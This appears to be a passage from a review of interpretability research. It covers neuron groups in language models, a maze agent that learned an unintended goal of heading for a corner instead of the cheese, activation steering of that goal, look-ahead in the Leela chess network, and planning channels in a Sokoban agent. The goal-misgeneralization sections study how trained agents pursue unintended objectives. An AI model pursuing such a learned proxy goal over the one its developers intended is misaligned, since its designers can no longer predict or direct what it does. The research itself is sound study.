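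The two studies probably found different things, which would explain why the models that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested lost almost everything when they lost their language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with made-up words, which picks out units that respond to ordinary language of any kind. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs, which pick out neurons that settle a detail, such as whether a noun should be plural. In an informal test, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of language neurons to zero and asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

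### Could the prompts explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words and formats, so they might share neurons for that reason alone. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains. The reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions.

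In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. So GPT-2 had a separate group of neurons for language, the one domain it could handle, but showed little sign of separate groups for the different kinds of reasoning. This is strong evidence that the prompts and the method don't produce the four domains in every language model.

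It is less clear what the large models have that GPT-2 lacks. If a model's output barely changes between two versions, attribution patching has little to measure, whether or not the model has specialized neurons. The large models also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and later training to follow instructions.

The team also repeated the clustering using prompt similarity instead of shared neurons. The best of four similarity measures matched the domains with an index of 0.39, well below 0.78. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the team adjusted for each measure.

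These checks compare the prompts but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that help choose between numbers would appear in the top sets for all of those tasks. This can't fully explain the overlap, because the formal group also includes logic problems with yes-or-no answers and programs that print words such as "apple". Comparing tasks with different kinds of reasoning but the same kind of answer would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of answer type.

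### Overlap before training

The remaining question is how much overlap exists before a model has learned anything. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia from scratch and ran attribution patching at every step. They used 14 tasks: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning.

Li and Li's main finding concerns three grammar tasks in which a noun must agree with a word such as "this" or "these". In the first, the noun has a regular plural ("that boy", "those boys"), and in the second it has an irregular one ("that axis", "those axes"). In the third, an adjective comes before the noun ("this bad dish", "these bad dishes"). They kept the top 1% of neurons for each task, 983 in all, and measured the share of neurons that two tasks had in common.

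With random weights, when the network could do neither task, the regular and irregular tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Li and Li report this as 3.6 times a task-independent baseline of 4.2%. But that baseline is the average overlap between the adjective task and each of the other two after one step of training, so it is not really independent of the tasks. Before training, those pairs overlapped by only 2.8% and 2.9%, which would make the ratio more than 5. The ratio would be about 15 if the baseline were the overlap between two random sets of neurons. The overlap is well above chance by any of these baselines.

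Li and Li leave the cause open, but the wording of the prompts probably explains much of it. In the regular and irregular tasks, the word that changes is the last one before the answer. Even a random neuron usually responds differently to "that" and "those", and at least in the first layer it does so in the same way in both tasks. In the adjective task, the last word before the answer is the adjective, which is the same in both versions.

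Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, because it runs alongside the first attention layer instead of after it. Its neurons should therefore have identical activations in the two versions of an adjective prompt, and their attributions should be zero, which is what Li and Li found. In another test, they inserted a random word between "this" or "these" and the noun, and the number of first-layer neurons in the top set barely changed, from 428 to 409. This result is harder to explain, because it could happen only if the inserted words differed between the two versions.

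### Two jumps during training

For the first 17 steps, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed between 13% and 16%. It rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19, fluctuated, then rose by 15.4 points at step 80 and stayed between 53% and 61%. A second training run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 74–75. Li and Li were raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, but the timing and size of the jumps did not closely follow these increases.

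The exact size of the jumps is uncertain because the measurements in the first run alternated between two procedures on odd and even steps, which adds an artificial wobble. But the overall rise is too large and lasting for this wobble to explain, as training more than tripled the overlap the network had with random weights.

The neurons in the shared set also kept changing. Over the first 85 steps, 2,303 different neurons belonged to it at some point, but only 165 belonged at both step 24 and step 80. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the roles of groups settled after about 15% of training, but those of single neurons settled only after about 75%. A list of "grammar neurons" from early in training may soon be out of date, even if two tasks continue to share a group.

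### Is overlap evidence of a learned module?

These results show that two tasks can share many important neurons without any learning. When Han and colleagues kept the top 1%, tasks in the same domain shared about 18% of their neurons on average, not much more than the 15.3% that Li and Li measured with random weights. The comparison is uneven because the 18% is an average over many different tasks, while the 15.3% comes from one pair of nearly identical tasks. Still, an overlap of this size is weak evidence of a learned module on its own. Researchers need to measure the overlap between the same two tasks in an untrained copy of the model, much as Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled ones. Han and colleagues did not do this for their six large models.

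Most of their result would probably hold up in such a test. The four physical tasks that Li and Li used have similar prompts, but Pythia hadn't learned them. For 81 of the first 85 steps, these tasks overlapped about as much with tasks from other domains as with each other. In GPT-2, tasks from domains the model couldn't handle didn't group together either. Similar prompts therefore don't always create a group, and the overlap with random weights may be limited to tasks that change the same words in the same position. Zhang and colleagues also found only chance overlap in untrained models, though they chose neurons in a different way.

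The ablations show that the shared neurons influence answers in a trained model, which overlap alone can't show. But they only partly solve the problem of similar prompts. If two addition tasks share neurons because both change the same digits, swapping the activations of those neurons will hurt performance on both. The most convincing cases are tasks that look different but belong to the same domain, such as arithmetic and code. Han and colleagues report that these share many more neurons than tasks from different domains do, but they don't give separate ablation results for such pairs.

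The two teams also disagree about why groups form. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering, both when the model runs and when it learns. Li and Li reply that this can't explain where the groups come from, because the groups exist before learning starts. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion. It comes from one grammatical construction in one small model, trained twice, and covers at most 165 training steps, whereas Pythia models normally train for 143,000. An overlap that first arises from similar wording could still grow, or spread to other tasks, because it reduces interference. Li and Li also didn't ablate any neurons, so it is unclear whether the early groups do anything.

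### Connections and independence

Neither study measured the connections between groups of neurons, so the results concern functional modularity only. In the models Han and colleagues tested, the neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons are also common in the early layers. Every neuron's output is available to later layers, so two groups can exchange information even if they share no neurons. Han and colleagues propose tracing how the language neurons supply information to the reasoning neurons, but have not yet done so.

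Neither study tested whether a group of neurons can work alone, by keeping it and switching off everything else. The top 0.1% of neurons would almost certainly fail this test, because they exclude the attention layers and any neuron that does the same work on both versions of a problem. A fair test would require finding those missing parts too, and some of them probably serve every domain.

None of the 46 tasks requires a model to compare possible courses of action. The neurons for formal reasoning help it reach an answer that follows from a rule, which is different from generating several plans and choosing one. If a language model plans, it could use the neurons in one of these groups or in all four.

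## Where a maze-solving agent represents its goal

In the red-door example, nobody could tell which goal the agent had learned until it met a blue door. If researchers could read the goal inside the network, they wouldn't have to wait for a situation that reveals it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal inside a network that had already learned an unintended one. They found only part of it, but they could use that part to steer the network.

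### Two destinations

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents, also trained 15 networks to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese for network n was always in the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current image of the maze.

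During training, heading for the top right always brought the mouse close to the cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it on the way to the corner. Networks 1 and 2, which had the smallest training regions, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

To see what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, the team ran it through 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner in a straight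 line, or far from the decision square in steps or in a straight line.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. Removing either of the other two distances lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, partly because they are strongly correlated. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is surprising, because an efficient route-finder would use only the number of steps. It is also the least secure of the three effects, since across 13 networks with different training regions it vanished in three and reversed in one, while the other two always had the same direction.

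Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The statistics alone don't establish this, because an agent following a single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner would be just as predictable. For example, Brown and Young gave each object one score for each of their maze agents, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The scores describe the agents' behaviour compactly, but this doesn't show that the network contains any scores.

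Separate evidence suggests that the corner attracts the mouse even without cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze, and the network still chose "up" with a probability above 80%. In another maze, where the route to the corner began by going left, it chose "left" with a probability of 96%. These results fit a preference for the corner better than a habit of going up, though each test used only one maze.

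### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations in total. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), describes how Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 such channels by eye.

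To test whether these channels affect behaviour by tracking the cheese, the team resampled them, a form of activation patching. They replaced the 11 channels' activations in one maze with those from a second maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

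A broader test gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in the probabilities of all moves over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the chosen channels, as it should. But replacing those channels caused a change about 70% as large even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have picked channels with unusually strong effects on behaviour. The average also includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so the results at decision squares are more informative.

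### Moving the target with one activation

The best-known experiment changes a single number. The team chose a square in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55, set the activation there to +5.5 and let the network finish its calculation. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. (They had adjusted the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.)

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and multiplied the probabilities of all the moves on the direct route from the start. Longer routes would automatically get lower scores, so they took a root:

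score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of moves and p₁ to pₜ are their probabilities. If every move has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 however long the route is.

This score can be high even when the mouse is unlikely to follow the whole route, so it is not a success rate. Suppose a route has ten moves, nine with a probability of 0.99 each and one, at a junction, with a probability of 0.05. The score is 0.73, but the mouse has less than a 5% chance of following the whole route.

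In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. They infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. That is likely, but a few activations set by hand may also be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

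Success also depended heavily on the target's location. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner, below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, and about 0.2 at 50 steps. Scores on the route were high partly because the mouse tends to go that way anyway, but the edit raised the average score at every distance. In a comment on the blog post, a member of the team guessed that in the largest mazes the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right one.

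The paper describes the network's goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because many channels track the same cheese, and distributed because the 11 channels only partly explain the mouse's attraction to the cheese. They are retargetable because an edit can redirect the mouse without retraining. But the channels aren't exact copies of each other. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

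### Steering a goal without finding all of it

When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened only slightly. The mouse can therefore pursue the cheese without this channel, even though one activation in it can redirect the mouse. Similarly, the masks used by Csordás and colleagues identified weights that were enough for a task but not necessary for it. Mini and colleagues do not report what happens when all 11 channels are set to zero, which would be the obvious next test.

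They also tried a broader edit. They recorded all 32,768 activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. The team did not identify any channels that represent this corner goal. They could strengthen the goal with a similar "top-right vector", made by comparing the original maze with one whose open squares extended further into the corner, but subtracting that vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

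One reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. The team answered that any motivation must consist of simple mechanical parts, and that channel 55 is one of them. That is fair, but the distinction matters for control, because changing the recorded position of the cheese redirects a mouse that already seeks cheese but gives no obvious way to make it seek something else.

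Another reader pointed out that erasing the cheese from the input picture would also make the mouse ignore it, so subtracting the cheese vector halfway through the network may show only that the network is still interpreting the picture at that point. The team's results partly support this. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

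*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a robot model that is told to pick up one of two objects. The researchers could redirect its planned reach to the other object by editing any one of three representations: the object's name in an early layer, the camera image a little later, or the representation from which the model reads its action near the end. The target passes through all three places, so a successful edit at one of them doesn't show that the model stores its goal there.

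An edit can also work through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) added vectors to the activations of two language models to make one put words into the past tense and the other translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference in activations between doing the task and not doing it. Edits of natural size at the same layer had little effect. This is a reason to trust the maze team's resampling, which uses activations the network produced itself, more than the hand-set value of +5.5.

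### What pushes the mouse towards the corner

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looked for the other goal near the end of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first move towards the cheese from up to right. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. When its total activation was high, the mouse almost always went up.

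In mazes like those in training, a high total also meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the cheese was often not up when the total was high, but the mouse went up anyway. In the next test, on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, zeroing channel 121 raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

This looks like removing part of the unwanted goal, but the test makes that result more likely because a mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner. The channel seems to carry a direction that may come from either goal. Zeroing 16 important channels in this layer changed many of the mouse's moves in one test maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

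### Goals in other agents

Channels that each track one target may be specific to agents with one kind of target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, and no object had channels of its own.

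In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Shifts this large may not resemble what the network normally does. A more natural edit set activations to zero in the parts of the grid that corresponded to three of the maze's four arms. The agent then always went to the fourth arm, whichever object was there. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network.

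Some agents may have no readable goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested a small version of a proposal to redirect an agent by changing the goal of its search process. The agent was a transformer with 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Probes on the model's activations could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes on the raw game state did about as well, and steering with the activation probes' directions failed.

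Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent to pursue single aims, such as hunting cows or making torches, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies. The researcher interprets these weights as strengthening reflexes tied to particular aims. They can't be redirected to an arbitrary new goal, so each new goal requires training the agent on it first.

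The maze results have similar limits. The detailed work on channels covers one small network, and the researchers picked the channels by eye, so they could easily have missed any that represent the cheese less visibly. None of the experiments tests whether the network compares routes before it moves. It might only combine an attraction to the cheese with an attraction to the corner. The Sokoban-playing network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by contrast, has channels that store plans.

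## Look-ahead in a chess network

Some chess moves are good only because of what follows them, so chess is a better setting than a maze for finding a network that plans ahead. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, combines a hand-written search procedure with a neural network that suggests promising moves. The network can also play without the search, by running once on a position and assigning a probability to each legal move. A bot that played this way, with a slightly smaller network, reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

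*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network has learned look-ahead, which means representing future moves and using them to choose the current move. Search is more demanding because it also requires comparing several lines of play.

The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own list of activations in every layer. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves at the squares those moves involve.

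The network was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's search, and learning to look ahead would help it do that. But it could also have learned a large set of rules of thumb that usually give the same answer.

### Puzzles that need look-ahead

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. To remove easy puzzles, they used a small chess network with 390,000 parameters and dropped any puzzle where it gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's correct moves. They also dropped puzzles where Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves. To keep the lines largely forced, they required the small network to give at least 50% to the opponent's best reply. This left 22,500 puzzles.

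In one of the selected puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the follow-up rook move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, including this one, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the selection. This is usually because the reply captures a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead is much stronger in puzzles with such a reply than in the others.

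### Patching the square of a future move

For activation patching, the team made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made the winning move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position.

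In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, and patching that square had the largest effect in early layers. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook would land two turns later. In the late layers, it came from patching g6, where the knight lands.

The same pattern held on average. The team measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the follow-up's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88, which would lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The team also found the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. This averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

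The opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding a good reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Heads that connect future moves to the present

Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every position, a head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determines how much information each square receives from every other. When the team patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

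In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in this head's table carried information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. In the knight puzzle, that would be from h4 to g6. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

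Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the follow-up. The team found 78 heads, about a fifth of the total, whose weights match the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They tested these heads on puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up. If the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook landed, except to the square it came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, made little difference.

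### Reading the follow-up with a probe

The team also trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square when given the first move's. Apart from a constant, it scores each candidate square s by

score(s) = (U hₛ) · (V h₁).

Here hₛ and h₁ are the lists of 768 activations at the candidate square and at the first move's landing square. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the dot product measures how well the results match.

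After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Accuracy is this high partly because the team kept only forced lines that Leela solves. The low accuracy on the random network shows that the probe can't easily get the answer from the raw position. But the probe might combine simpler features that the trained network computes, such as which squares a rook can reach and which squares near the king are undefended. The patching and attention results are better evidence that the network uses what is stored on these squares.

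### How localized the look-ahead is

L12H12's key weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights, and look-ahead does not seem to be confined to it. In most puzzles, removing this weight reduced the log odds by less than 1.5. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the head's other weights mattered more.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by where the moves land. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 was the most important head for this pattern. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more for 111, where all three moves land on the same square, and no single head had a strong effect for 122 or 123. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, and L12H17 in those that didn't.

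The activations that matter are also on h4 in one puzzle and on other squares in others, so ablating a fixed set of squares would not remove look-ahead. The heads are better candidates for a module because their parameters are the same in every position, but the piece-movement heads are spread across all the layers and probably also perform simpler functions. The feed-forward layers may contribute too, but these ablations covered only attention.

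### How far ahead it reaches

Cruz also looked for later moves and reports that the network processes information about moves up to the seventh. This count includes the opponent's replies and the move the network is about to make, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than one on a random network.

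The evidence for the fifth move is better but depends on the pattern. Patching its square had a strong effect in 11223, where the opponent twice replies on the square the solver has just moved to, and almost none in 11233. Patching the third move's square likewise had a stronger effect in 112 than in 122. In some patterns, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

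Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms at different depths instead of learning separate ones for each turn. A search would need this kind of reuse. But some patterns, such as 12334, don't fit, and Cruz formed the hypothesis from the same results that support it.

### When other preferences override look-ahead

Look-ahead can also favour a move that the network doesn't play. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), later revised and retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek measured which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the usual output stage.

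Most of the network's playing strength appears late. In a tournament between these shortened networks, those that stopped after layers 11, 12 and 13 had ratings of 1117, 1356 and 1670, and the full network reached 2268. But later layers also discarded some correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first after some earlier layer but not in the final output.

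In one position, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The full network ranks retreating the queen to c8 above the capture.

| Stopped after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The team repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, and probes identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, removing L12H12's key weight lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead still supported the right move, but something else outweighed it.

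Sandmann and colleagues' conclusion that look-ahead computes the correct solutions in these puzzles is too strong for some of them, because a correct move can rank first for a simpler reason. The winning capture already had a probability of 45.7% after layer 0, long before L12H12 could contribute, perhaps because the early layers favour captures in general.

The most useful test of this covered 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Removing L12H12's key weight displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, while removing the head's other weights displaced it in 9.8%. Also removing the corresponding weight in L13H3 raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%, so L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. These are lower bounds on how often the correct move depended on look-ahead, since the information could have taken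 other routes.

### A learned preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a preference for safe play. They scored moves with the formulas for threats and king safety from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The early and middle layers gave more weight to creating threats, while the late layers gave more to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network played a quiet move in 68.3% of them.

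To test the explanation, the researchers changed the activations after layer 13 in the direction that makes the final output depend less on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random changes helped much less.

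This is good evidence that the right move could still be recovered, but weaker evidence about what suppressed it. The change was half as large as the average activation vector in that layer, so it may do more than undo the final layer's effect. Most of the solutions are also aggressive, so almost any push towards aggression should help. The team partly answered this objection by showing that three of their four safety measures worked better than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict.

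The training objective doesn't explain the failures. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. But the final layer usually helps. Before that layer, the correct move ranked first in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

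An observer who had found L12H12 and decoded the follow-up move with a probe could therefore still mispredict the network's move. Look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and predicting the output requires knowing how strong the others are. An observer could also wrongly conclude from a bad move that the network can't find the right one. The network may have computed the right move, and a modest change to its activations or its situation could lead it to play that move.

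### Look-ahead or search?

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz looked for comparison in about 600 puzzles selected from four million. In each, Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and both moves led to predictable continuations. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. L12H12 carried information within each line but not between them. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report parallel reasoning in Leela and note that it fits the design of the output stage.

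So more than one line can influence the choice, but this doesn't show that the network searches. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so weakening one of two leading moves will usually strengthen the other. Two separate look-ahead calculations, each adding to the score of its own first move, would produce Cruz's result. The output stage would then favour the higher score, as in any classifier. A search would also estimate how good the position is at the end of each line and use those estimates to choose.

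Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of winning, provides some evidence against a complete search. In the queen puzzle, it gave Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the winning capture and 99.8% after it. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average was 21.6% before the solution's first move and 75.6% after it. The gap was smaller in solved puzzles, with averages of 63.0% and 88.6%. If Leela had followed the winning line in the forgotten puzzles and recognized the win, its estimates before the first move should have been higher. The test isn't decisive, because this output is computed from the final layer, where the network already favors another move.

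The evidence supports learned look-ahead in some tactical positions, mainly along forced lines and over two or three of the player's own moves. It doesn't establish search, and nobody has found the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. Cruz also acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Telling them apart would require tracing how the network builds a line of play step by step, as researchers have done for a much smaller network that plays Sokoban.

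## Planning in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and most levels require planning many moves ahead. Researchers have traced how one small network plans, from the first fragments of a path to the move it plays.

The network's design, DRC(3,3), comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is a convolutional LSTM with three layers of 32 channels. Each channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. The three layers run three times before every move, which makes nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a "tick". A fully connected output layer then picks up, down, left or right, and the network carries its activations over to the next move.

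The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure or knowledge of the game's rules. It received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. The standard levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer wall.

### Early signs of planning

A planner should do better when it has more computation before it acts. Guez and colleagues tested this by showing trained networks the starting position up to ten extra times before letting them move. This raised performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without convolutions did not improve.

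Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and used probes to look for its plan. One probe read the 32 activations at a single square in one layer and predicted which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next arrive. Both did far better than probes on the raw board. Over successive ticks, the predicted paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

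Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to favour the long route. Adding them in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In some levels, the network first represented a path along a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. They took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though they based this on selected examples rather than a measurement.

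Using another copy of the network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found a likely reason why thinking time helps. The agent often walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to have learned to walk in circles because this gives it more time to compute before a push it can't undo.

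### The path channels

Probes can detect a plan without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the channels and weights of the same trained network in *Interpreting learned search*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels, labeled those they could, and tested the labels by changing activations.

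The plan is in "path channels". Each box channel stands for a direction, and a strong activation at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The agent channels work the same way.

| Group | What it represents | Channels | Intervention success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box paths | Direction in which a box will leave each square | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 10 | 53.2% |
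| Combined paths | Two or more directions together | 29 | not reported |
| Next move, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, pooled | The next move, across the whole grid | 4 | 99.7% |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 | not reported |

The last column comes from 10,000 moves in which the team edited a group's activations to make the agent do something else. Editing box and agent paths together worked 88.1% of the time. The agent channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one. As expected, the next-move channels have near-perfect scores, because the output layer reads the pooled next-move channels directly.

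The standard was lenient because an edit counted as a success if it could produce any alternative move. The 2024 box probe scored 82.5% by a similar standard but only 49.3% when averaged over all attempts.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second will later go down, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it blocks "down" from entering the short-term channels. Once the first box has moved, "down" is no longer blocked and replaces "right" in the short-term channels.

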